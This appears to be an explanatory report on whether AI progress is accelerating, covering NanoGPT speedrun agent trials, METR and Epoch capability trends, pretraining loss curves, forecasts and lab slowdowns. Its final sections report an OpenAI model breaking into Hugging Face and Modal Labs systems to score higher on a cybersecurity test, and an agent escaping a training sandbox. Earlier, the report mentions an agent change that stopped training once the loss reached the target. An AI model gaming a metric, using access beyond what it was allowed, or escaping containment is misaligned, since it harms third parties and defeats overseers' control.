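Contestants in the main NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a language model with 124 million adjustable numbers to a fixed pretraining loss in the least time, using eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026) sorted the records by how original their ideas were. The best-known idea is Muon, a new method of adjusting the model's numbers during training, which cut the time by 21%. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2, later adopted it.

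Most of the speed-up came from fairly simple ideas. Those that METR classed as shallow or moderate produced a 21-fold speed-up, and deeper ones contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5. An AI that never had a deep idea could therefore be very useful, at least until the simple ones ran out. However, many of the simple ideas came from other people's research, so the contest record doesn't include the effort of finding them.

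Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. METR rated all four shallow or moderate, and two of them saved only about 1% each. One system found that the software had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. METR does not conclude that AI ideas are shallower than human ones, because four cases are too few and recent human contributions look similar.

To measure expenditure horizons on the speedrun, METR first estimated how much it costs people to make an improvement. Based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates for all the records, it estimated that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models then tried to beat the March 2026 record. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including computing costs.

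GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. Their scores seemed to improve during the runs, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the tests, because training times vary randomly. Claude Opus 4.8 did best. It made the training about 1.5% faster, and its horizon was $3,300, which would pay for about 22 hours of human work. GPT-5.5 came second, with training about 1% faster and a horizon of $2,300.

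Some of these gains were not very useful. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs". One rejected change stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. But the maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data.

The horizons depend on the assumed cost of human work. If people can find a 1% improvement for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The speed-ups of 1% to 1.5% don't depend on this assumption, so they are more reliable. The experiment tested agents working alone, and people using the same agents might have done better.

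Newer models have done much better on a separate version of the contest, in which contestants may change only the training procedure and try to use as few training steps as possible. In May, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks. Both beat the human mark of 2,990 steps, and Opus reached 2,930. People have since brought the record down to 2,600.

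Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test, with 18 models and no internet access. The models started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, cut this to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. GPT-5.5 closed only 8%, which suggests that its success in May depended a lot on having other people's entries to build on. Fable 5's best run lasted nearly nine days and GPT-5.5's about one, but Fable 5 had already closed 41% of the gap after its first day.

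None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same good ideas, and the better models stood out by how they tested those ideas. Weaker models dropped an idea after a single noisy result or treated a bug in their own code as a flaw in the idea. Fable 5 retested changes that had failed separately and found pairs that worked together.

These results fit the apple-picking model in that even the best agent reached a limit short of the human record. But they also challenge it, because if one generation of AI models can close several times as much of the gap as another, AI's abilities are growing quickly, and a series of one-off jumps could add up to fast progress. However, Fable 5 was catching up with people in this test, which is easier than discovering something new.

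### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

Even rapid progress on training methods might not make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow kind feeds back into AI research, so progress on narrow capabilities could keep accelerating even while progress on broad ones slowed.

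Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in eight, then in five, and these doublings raise a broad measure of ability by six points, then three, then one. That measure grows by 0.5 points a month at first, then by a little under 0.4, and finally by 0.2, so most users would see a slowdown even though efficiency gains are accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration would probably extend to mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and might eventually spread to other work.

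The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 mathematical results from October 2026. In *The Mathocalypse*, however, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that some of the ideas will prove useful once people understand them.

Even a narrow acceleration may be temporary. The growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect could end because the part AI improves has limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast. The spurts could also end because the parts AI doesn't help with start to limit overall progress.

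Suppose a training run takes 100 days and AI can speed up half the work. Successive generations of AI make that half 1.2, 1.5, 3, and then 10 times faster.

| AI generation | Work AI speeds up | Other work | Total | Gain in overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 days | 50 days | 100 days | |
| 1 | 42 days | 50 days | 92 days | 9% |
| 2 | 28 days | 50 days | 78 days | 18% |
| 3 | 9 days | 50 days | 59 days | 31% |
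| 4 | 1 day | 50 days | 51 days | 16% |

The overall gain halves in the fourth generation, even though its AI is the best yet, and the fifth can add at most 2%. After three generations, someone watching only the total would reasonably have concluded that progress was accelerating. Progress speeds up again only if AI starts to help with the other 50 days.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with the parts of AI development that take few resources to test, such as the software that runs finished models, and least with new model designs. Speeding up one part can have little effect on the whole process. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves programs, made an important piece of the software used to train Gemini 23% faster, but this shortened the training by only 1%. That piece must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even reducing its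 running time to zero would have saved no more than that.

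## Whether AI progress has already accelerated

On the broadest measures available, frontier models have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before. Most of that speed-up seems to have come from a new way of training models, at a time when AI could do very little research. In 2026 a second change appeared, this time in OpenAI's pretraining loss, and people disagree about whether AI helped cause it.

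### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. Each model in this selection from Epoch AI's data had the highest score when it was released.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 |
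| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |

The record rose 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4, then 15 points in the next eight months. Much of the second rise came with OpenAI's first reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. But about five of the 15 points came with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, four months before any reasoning model was on sale.

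The size of the speed-up is uncertain because few of today's benchmarks suit the oldest models. GPT-4's score could plausibly be anywhere from 115 to 133, a range wider than the gain from GPT-4 to o1. Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023.

A later analysis by Epoch AI estimates that frontier scores have risen 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. It describes the newer trend as linear, so progress sped up once and then held a steady pace, whereas in a self-sustaining acceleration it would keep speeding up.

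There may have been a second step since then. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Adding 14 points a year to o1's score gives about 169 by that date, so Fable 5.2 was perhaps four months ahead of that pace. That is a small lead for one model, and Epoch AI's estimates for older models shift slightly when it updates the index.

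### Time horizons

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. It revised its set of tasks in January 2026 because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR (2026)) and few were still hard for the best models. On the revised set, horizons doubled about every four months among models released in 2024 and 2025, and about every three months among models released in 2025 alone. Doubling every four months multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, compared with 3.3 for doubling every seven months.

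Epoch AI found a smaller change in the same measure, a 40% acceleration in October 2024. That would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. The estimates all show that progress sped up, but how much depends on which tasks and models the analyst includes.

On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made forecasts for 2026. A month later, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

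By April 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours, according to Globaia, which adds that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. It was two hours in September 2025, so the apparent doubling time is about two months. Some of this growth comes from METR changing the tasks between the two measurements.

A long horizon is hard to measure because METR needs some tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans almost four doublings, or 15 months of progress at the four-month rate. METR's Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, also covers a second measure, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

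The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known, although sometimes only a few people tried the task and sometimes none succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for these uncertainties. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but every version of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If METR has overestimated every human time by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same.

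METR may have given its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this. If it did, those tasks were measured as shorter than they would have been for the people who did the easy ones. The recent horizons would then be too short, and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful test for acceleration so far. It examined the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

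To build the mathematics index, Epoch AI needed to compare models that had taken different tests. It used a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*. The chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If *a* is 1, a model one unit more able has a 73% chance, and a model two units more able has 88%. With enough shared questions, a computer can estimate all the abilities and difficulties together.

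Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means a constant pace. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and a third had a single break at whatever date fitted best. The other five bent upwards by varying amounts. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve can always be made to fit past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their predictions. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and compared their predictions with later scores. It then added the next model, fitted the curves again, and repeated this through the end of the data. The main measure was each curve's average error over the six months after each fit. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out individual models would change which curve predicted best, and whether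 a burst of releases could be mistaken for faster progress.

For the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, predicted best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the pair would have predicted, since nobody in June 2024 would have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models. Several of the upward-bending curves also did well, so it is unclear whether the pace increased once or is still increasing. If yearly gains went from 6 points to 14 in one step, the next two years should bring 14 each, but if they rose through 6, 10 and 14, the next two might bring 18 and 22.

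Scores on WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The test also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI might have missed a real change.

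The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies have trained their models hardest. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures. If the new training method helped mainly on checkable tasks, progress on all three would speed up together, while work such as planning a study would improve at its old pace.

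### How the choice of scale matters

Whether progress is accelerating can also depend on the units used to measure it. In this imaginary series, a model's time horizon doubles every six months. The last column assumes that the model has the same chance of failing in each hour of work.

| Months | Time horizon | Doublings so far | Chance of finishing a 16-hour project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 0.002% |
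| 6 | 2 hours | 1 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 4 hours | 2 | 6% |
| 18 | 8 hours | 3 | 25% |
| 24 | 16 hours | 4 | 50% |
| 30 | 32 hours | 5 | 71% |

The series is a straight line when plotted in doublings and an increasingly steep upward curve when plotted in hours. The chance of finishing the project rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Someone could accurately describe the same models as improving steadily, accelerating, or starting to slow down, depending on which column they chose.

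METR's convention of treating steady doubling as a constant pace is sensible, but it assumes that going from one hour to two is as much progress as going from ten to twenty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested something close to this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that it fails between about two and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

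Frontier models crossed most of that easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up in time horizons around then may reflect the tasks rather than faster progress. If the tasks explained all of it, the doublings should have slowed again once models passed 30 minutes, but METR's figures for 2025 show them coming even faster.

The best evidence of acceleration is a sudden jump in the growth rate, as long as the scale has no irregularity at the same point, like the one Fithian found. For example, if a model family's horizon is 10 hours and its growth jumps from 10% a month to 20%, its growth in hours jumps from one hour a month to two, which is also a doubling. Any other scale that varies smoothly with these two would show the same doubling at that moment. A gentle curve is weaker evidence because a suitable choice of scale can straighten it.

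### What pretraining loss measures

The sharpest break in trend so far is in pretraining loss. Suppose a model predicts two words of a text it has never seen, giving the correct first word a probability of 1/2 and the correct second word a probability of 1/8. The loss for each word is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, which is about 0.69 for the first and 2.08 for the second. The average loss, 1.39, is the log-perplexity.

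The perplexity is e to the power 1.39, which is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely words. If a better model gave the second word a probability of one quarter, the log-perplexity would fall to 1.04 and the perplexity to 2.8.

Unlike benchmark scores, loss does not saturate in the usual way. Even an excellent model cannot predict every word, so small improvements remain measurable for a long time. Measuring it also does not require people to judge which questions are hard. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress in prediction is key to understanding how AI advances, and wants companies to use the measure when they agree on safety limits.

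On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. It tested them all on the same code, which came from its own codebase and was kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, as in the example, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

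Two slopes are hard to estimate precisely from thirteen data points. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now says the loss has fallen four to ten times faster since early 2026, depending on how one fits the trend.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Pretraining started to improve again with GPT-5.3. The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is very large, and an unreleased OpenAI model is even further ahead.

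Some of the flatness may come from GPT-4o's new set of tokens, the word fragments that a model predicts. Suppose a passage has 25 tokens and a total loss of 25, so the average loss per token is 1. If a new scheme splits the passage into 20 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well has an average of 1.25. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart does not correct for this. An uncorrected change would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and so exaggerate the later speed-up, but it would not explain a fall in loss that began two years after GPT-4o.

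The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, since OpenAI admits its test set is small. The set is also narrow. If a company trains its models on more and more code, they may improve faster at predicting code than at predicting other text.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by its chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

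The two curves cannot go on one chart, because the companies tested their models on different text. The next word of a legal contract is easier to predict than the next word of a poem, so a model with a loss of 1.0 on contracts might be worse than one with a loss of 2.0 on poems. The slopes are not comparable either, since the same improvement in a model may lower its loss more on one kind of text than on another. The only valid comparison is whether and when each company's curve gets steeper.

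### Why the capability scores did not bend too

The benchmark scores of OpenAI's models mostly don't show the acceleration one would expect if the company's pretraining began to improve so much faster in February 2026. Techkoll reports that METR finds no break at that time in either the ECI or its own MCI.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that gap equals more than a year and a half of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan likewise points out that large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains on the ECI but almost no change in loss.

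In a 5 December note that had less review than METR's usual reports, three METR researchers proposed an explanation for the mismatch. They think models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, or roughly how much they gain from working at length. Benchmark scores depend on both this skill and pretraining, and the balance between them has shifted over time at OpenAI.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that better pretraining adds 2 points to the ECI in one year and better use of long answers adds 12. The next year, pretraining adds 10 and long answers add 4. The total is 14 in both years, so the index rises in a straight line even though the loss falls much faster in the second year. If this is what happened, pretraining took over from long answers as the main source of progress in 2026. The pace would then pick up only if both sources did well at the same time.

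### Reinforcement learning and the 2024 speed-up

The best models in April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had time horizons of minutes. A year later, METR's trial found that AI made experienced developers slower. AI-assisted research therefore cannot explain much of the 2024 speed-up. People developed reasoning models with existing methods and chips, so the pace of progress can double without AI speeding up AI research.

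Large-scale reinforcement learning may also explain a later speed-up at Anthropic. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), separated the ECI record by company and found that the acceleration of 2024 happened at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company has had just one doubling, which is what one would expect if large-scale reinforcement learning reached Anthropic later. Many people credit Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents, but nostalgebraist argues that if agents had caused a new acceleration on top of the old one, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did originally.

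Epoch AI's table supports the first half of this argument. OpenAI's best score rose by about 4 points a year between GPT-3.5 and the last version of GPT-4o before reasoning models, and by 12 or 13 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's rose by 11.6 points a year from Claude 2 to October 2024 and by 14.5 from then to November 2025, which is only a slight acceleration.

The second half of nostalgebraist's argument is less well supported. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its pace changed. For nostalgebraist to be right, that model must have been trained with much less reinforcement learning than those that followed. This is plausible, but Anthropic has not published the figures that would confirm it.

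METR, which saw some of Anthropic's private data, estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress there had about doubled. Its chart uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes unreleased models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart without METR's trend lines and found that it also fits quite well with a single jump at Claude Mythos, which belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, after which scores rise 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had ruled out a jump with no change in pace, but a jump followed by a smaller speedup is harder to rule out.

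A jump from a bigger model brings forward some progress that would have come later anyway, so it is weak evidence of how fast the next models will improve. If Anthropic's staff were getting more done with Mythos, one would expect a steeper slope after the jump, though dprkay would expect a fairly long delay before such help showed up in new models.

### Catching up after two slow years

The leading alternative to AI-assisted research as an explanation for OpenAI's loss is that the company was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Around March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart, OpenAI had a new model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI applied two years of ordinary human progress all at once, then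 used the chips it had accumulated in the meantime for a few larger training runs, which may have overlapped. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for these runs, since outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months.

gw calls this the null hypothesis and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out. Some arithmetic supports that view. In standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in training compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. If each increase removes a tenth of the part that training can still reduce, that part goes from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, with falls of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. Steady growth in compute should therefore make the curve flatten, and Cotra and Denain note that scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

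Even without that flattening, for the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency must go through 7.1 times as many tenfold increases a year. If that product had grown tenfold a year before 2026, it would have had to grow more than ten-million-fold a year since, which is impossible. If it has grown tenfold a year since February, it was growing only about 1.4-fold a year before, far less than the industry's usual pace. On either assumption, the long flat stretch is more unusual than the fall that followed it.

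Anthropic's curve also fits this explanation. Its loss kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was flat, so it would have had less catching up to do, and its change of pace in 2026 was less clear.

AI may still have contributed, since OpenAI's researchers credit Codex with helping on pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, but that model came out months after the break. AI is much less likely to have caused the break itself. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic still did little research on their own in early 2026, and the research behind a model released that spring was done even earlier. Pachocki expects a burst of advances in pretraining algorithms, with AI contributing, possibly as early as 2027. If he is right, most of AI's effect on loss is still to come.

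### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap, since catching up involves larger training runs and a better model can help with all the others. But they have different implications for what should happen next.

| Explanation | What should happen to loss | What should happen to capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted research | Falls faster with each generation, at every company that relies on agents | Rise faster and faster, after a delay |
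| Larger training runs | Falls only as fast as compute allows, in shrinking steps | Jump with each larger model |
| Reinforcement learning | Hardly changes | Rise quickly, then slow down as its share of compute levels off |
| OpenAI catching up | Falls more slowly at OpenAI once the backlog is gone | Little lasting change in pace |

Gains from reinforcement learning should slow down because companies have been scaling it up from a small base. Suppose it takes 1% of a company's training compute and its share grows fivefold a year. After two years the share is 25%, and it cannot grow fivefold again. From then on, the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. Frontier scores rose by a steady 14 points a year up to late 2025, with no sign of this limit, and Fable 5.2 scored above that trend. If the limit is close, something else has been making up the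 difference, and better pretraining is an obvious candidate.

OpenAI's next few models should help to decide between the explanations for the faster fall in its log-perplexity. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year for four years, then at a rate of 0.156 a year for eight months. The total fall was about 0.19, an average of 0.04 a year. If OpenAI was only catching up, the rate should soon return to about that average. If log-perplexity is still falling by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, two years of delayed human research will no longer be enough to explain it. OpenAI would then have to show how much its training runs had grown before anyone could say how much of the fall was due to AI.

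## Forecasts and deliberate slowdowns

Forecasts about AI research can seem to disagree more than they do, because some are about what AI will be able to do and others are about how fast it will improve. Someone could expect AI to do most AI research by 2028 and still doubt that progress would then speed up much. The pace also depends partly on companies, which can choose to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

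### A threefold acceleration before 2029

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study run with the Forecasting Research Institute, is unusual because its main question is about acceleration itself. Eight experts with experience of AI research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions, estimated the probability that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

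METR defined progress as growth in effective compute, which combines bigger training runs with better methods. The growth from an old model to a new one is how many times as much computing power the old model's developers would have needed to match the new one using only the methods of their time. If the new model used twice the compute, and its methods needed only half as much compute for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

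A threefold acceleration would fit six years of progress into two, which takes far more than tripling the annual growth factor because growth compounds. Suppose that in a typical year training compute grew fourfold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, in line with the estimates in earlier sections. Effective compute would then grow 12-fold a year, or about three million-fold in six years. Matching that in two years would require 1,728-fold growth each year. If training compute still grew only fourfold a year, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 432. Both groups thought a significant acceleration in compute itself was unlikely, and that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely to speed up.

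The medians are rough. Some participants' answers to the same question differed by several orders of magnitude, and only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. METR treats the results as suggestive.

Progress has sped up since the pilot, though probably by less than a factor of three. Before April 2024, the ECI trend was 8 points a year. If each point stands for the same percentage growth in effective compute, tripling that pace would mean about 24 points a year for two years in a row. The trend since 2024 has been 14 or 15. The record rose 20 points between Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5.2 a year later, which is closer to that pace, but this covers only one year and depends on two models. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, though OpenAI may partly have been catching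 up.

These changes make the event more likely than it seemed in August 2025, but there is little time left. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin by the start of 2027. Progress could be slow at first and very fast later, but it would have to average three times the old pace over the whole period.

### Forecasts of what AI will be able to do

Most other forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but gives no probability of success. OpenAI intends this system to work under human supervision, so it would be a weaker achievement than an AI that builds its successor alone.

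The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. According to a reader's comment on the project's blog, the forecasters' medians range from 2027 to 2030, and their model gives June 2028. By May 2026 the project had found that coding agents were improving faster than it expected. Forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, he cut the task length to one year. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the lower requirement brings the date forward by about six months.

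In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a simpler, eight-parameter version of the project's model. METR lists the simpler model's main result as 99% automation of AI R&D in about 2032. Some of the gap between 2028 and 2032 comes from the different milestones, because AI R&D includes choosing experiments and judging results as well as coding. Kwa's forecast also predates most of the 2026 evidence on how much agents help researchers.

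| Who | What would happen | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's experts | Three times the 2018–2024 pace for two years | Before 2029 | 20% |
| METR's superforecasters | The same | Before 2029 | 8% |
| Clark | AI that can build its own successor | By the end of 2028 | 60% |
| OpenAI | Automated researcher under supervision | By March 2028 | None given (a goal) |
| AI Futures Project's model | AI that can do all of a company's coding | June 2028 | Central estimate |
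| Kwa | 99% of AI R&D automated | About 2032 | Central estimate |

Clark's 60% is compatible with the experts' 20%. If such an AI has a 60% chance of arriving, and a third of those cases lead to a threefold acceleration within METR's two-year period, the chance of that acceleration is 20%. If an AI that could build its successor arrived in late 2028, it would also be too late to have much effect on that period.

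### Where the forecasters disagree

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that self-improvement is real but loses too much at each step to run away. In the feedback models described earlier, the loop exists but its strength stays below 1. He can therefore accept all the evidence that AI speeds up research today and still reject the prediction of an intelligence explosion.

Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, written in early 2026, assumes that AI companies will automate much of their research and considers how much difference that would make. It imagines a company with 1,000 research staff, 800 looking for gains within current methods and 200 looking for new methods. Researchers have been making training about four times as efficient each year. If ten times as many researchers found ten times as much, the yearly gain would be 40-fold. The essay considers this unlikely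 because people may already be finding most of the practical improvements. If so, AI researchers might double the yearly gain to eightfold, or raise it by only a fifth, to 4.8-fold.

Adding fourfold growth in training compute makes these cases comparable with METR's question. A steady pace again means a constant number of doublings each year.

| Case | Yearly efficiency gain | Doublings of effective compute per year | Pace compared with no AI researchers |
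|---|---|---|---|
| No AI researchers | 4-fold | 4 | 1 |
| Gain rises by a fifth | 4.8-fold | 4.3 | 1.1 times |
| Gain doubles | 8-fold | 5 | 1.25 times |
| Gain rises tenfold | 40-fold | 7.3 | 1.8 times |

Even the most optimistic case falls well short of a threefold acceleration. But the table covers only a one-time increase in research staff. If each year's better models added more researchers, or much better ones, the gains could keep growing. People who expect an explosion think these additions would more than offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

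Hyperdimensional describes another obstacle: if compute is scarce, people at the company still have to argue over which experiments get it, and settling those arguments is much harder to automate than coding. It nevertheless expected faster progress in 2026 than in any earlier year, partly because companies were about to start using much larger data centres. Faster progress in 2026 would therefore not show that automated researchers caused it.

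Participants in METR's pilot also gave forecasts that assumed AI had reached particular milestones. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median probability of a threefold acceleration was 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Both groups still thought the acceleration would probably not happen, but most of the gap between their original forecasts had disappeared. The superforecasters' lower original figure therefore seems to reflect doubt that AI would reach that milestone in time.

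The two groups disagreed again about what would happen if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration was then more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. So the main disagreement is about how much a company gains once AI can do the whole job. One side thinks a vast supply of AI researchers would overcome the other obstacles, while the other expects scarce compute, slow experiments and harder problems to cancel out most of the benefit.

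None of these forecasts uses PhD-level test scores as the trigger. Participants in the pilot gave little weight even to scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take a person about a day. Many already expected AI to saturate it by 2027. One participant compared such results to teaching to the test, and another thought RE-Bench missed the novelty and open-ended planning that research needs. Scores on chemistry or physics exams should be even less useful to forecasters, because those exams are further from AI research than RE-Bench is.

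### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also announced preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules.

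In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for release. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some of this work had resumed by 19 August, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller runs continued. Altman still expected to release a new model soon, but thought the slowdown would affect later ones. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources towards safety.

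OpenAI also limited Astra to its more secure research systems. Astra-class experiments lost 59% of their compute, but experiments on other models used about 85% of what was freed. Only about 9% of the compute previously used for Astra-class experiments therefore no longer went to experiments. If Astra-class experiments had previously used a third of OpenAI's experimental compute, the total would have fallen by only 3%.

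A partial pause that restricts only large training runs may slow progress less than the word "pause" suggests. Researchers can still use smaller models to find better ways to filter training data or schedule chips, then apply them when the larger run starts. The restriction would still delay some progress, because researchers can't find every useful method on small models.

The new safety measures may slow OpenAI more than the two-week halt did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. With a fixed supply of chips, it could run those models about 17% less throughout the year, whereas a two-week halt removes about 4% of a year.

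OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping both training and testing of its most capable models, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a computer system meant to be sealed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company called the pause "a real competitive cost". It had still released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra by November, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the pauses delayed them. According to 刘, some commenters suspected that companies might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly.

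### Anthropic's six-week delay

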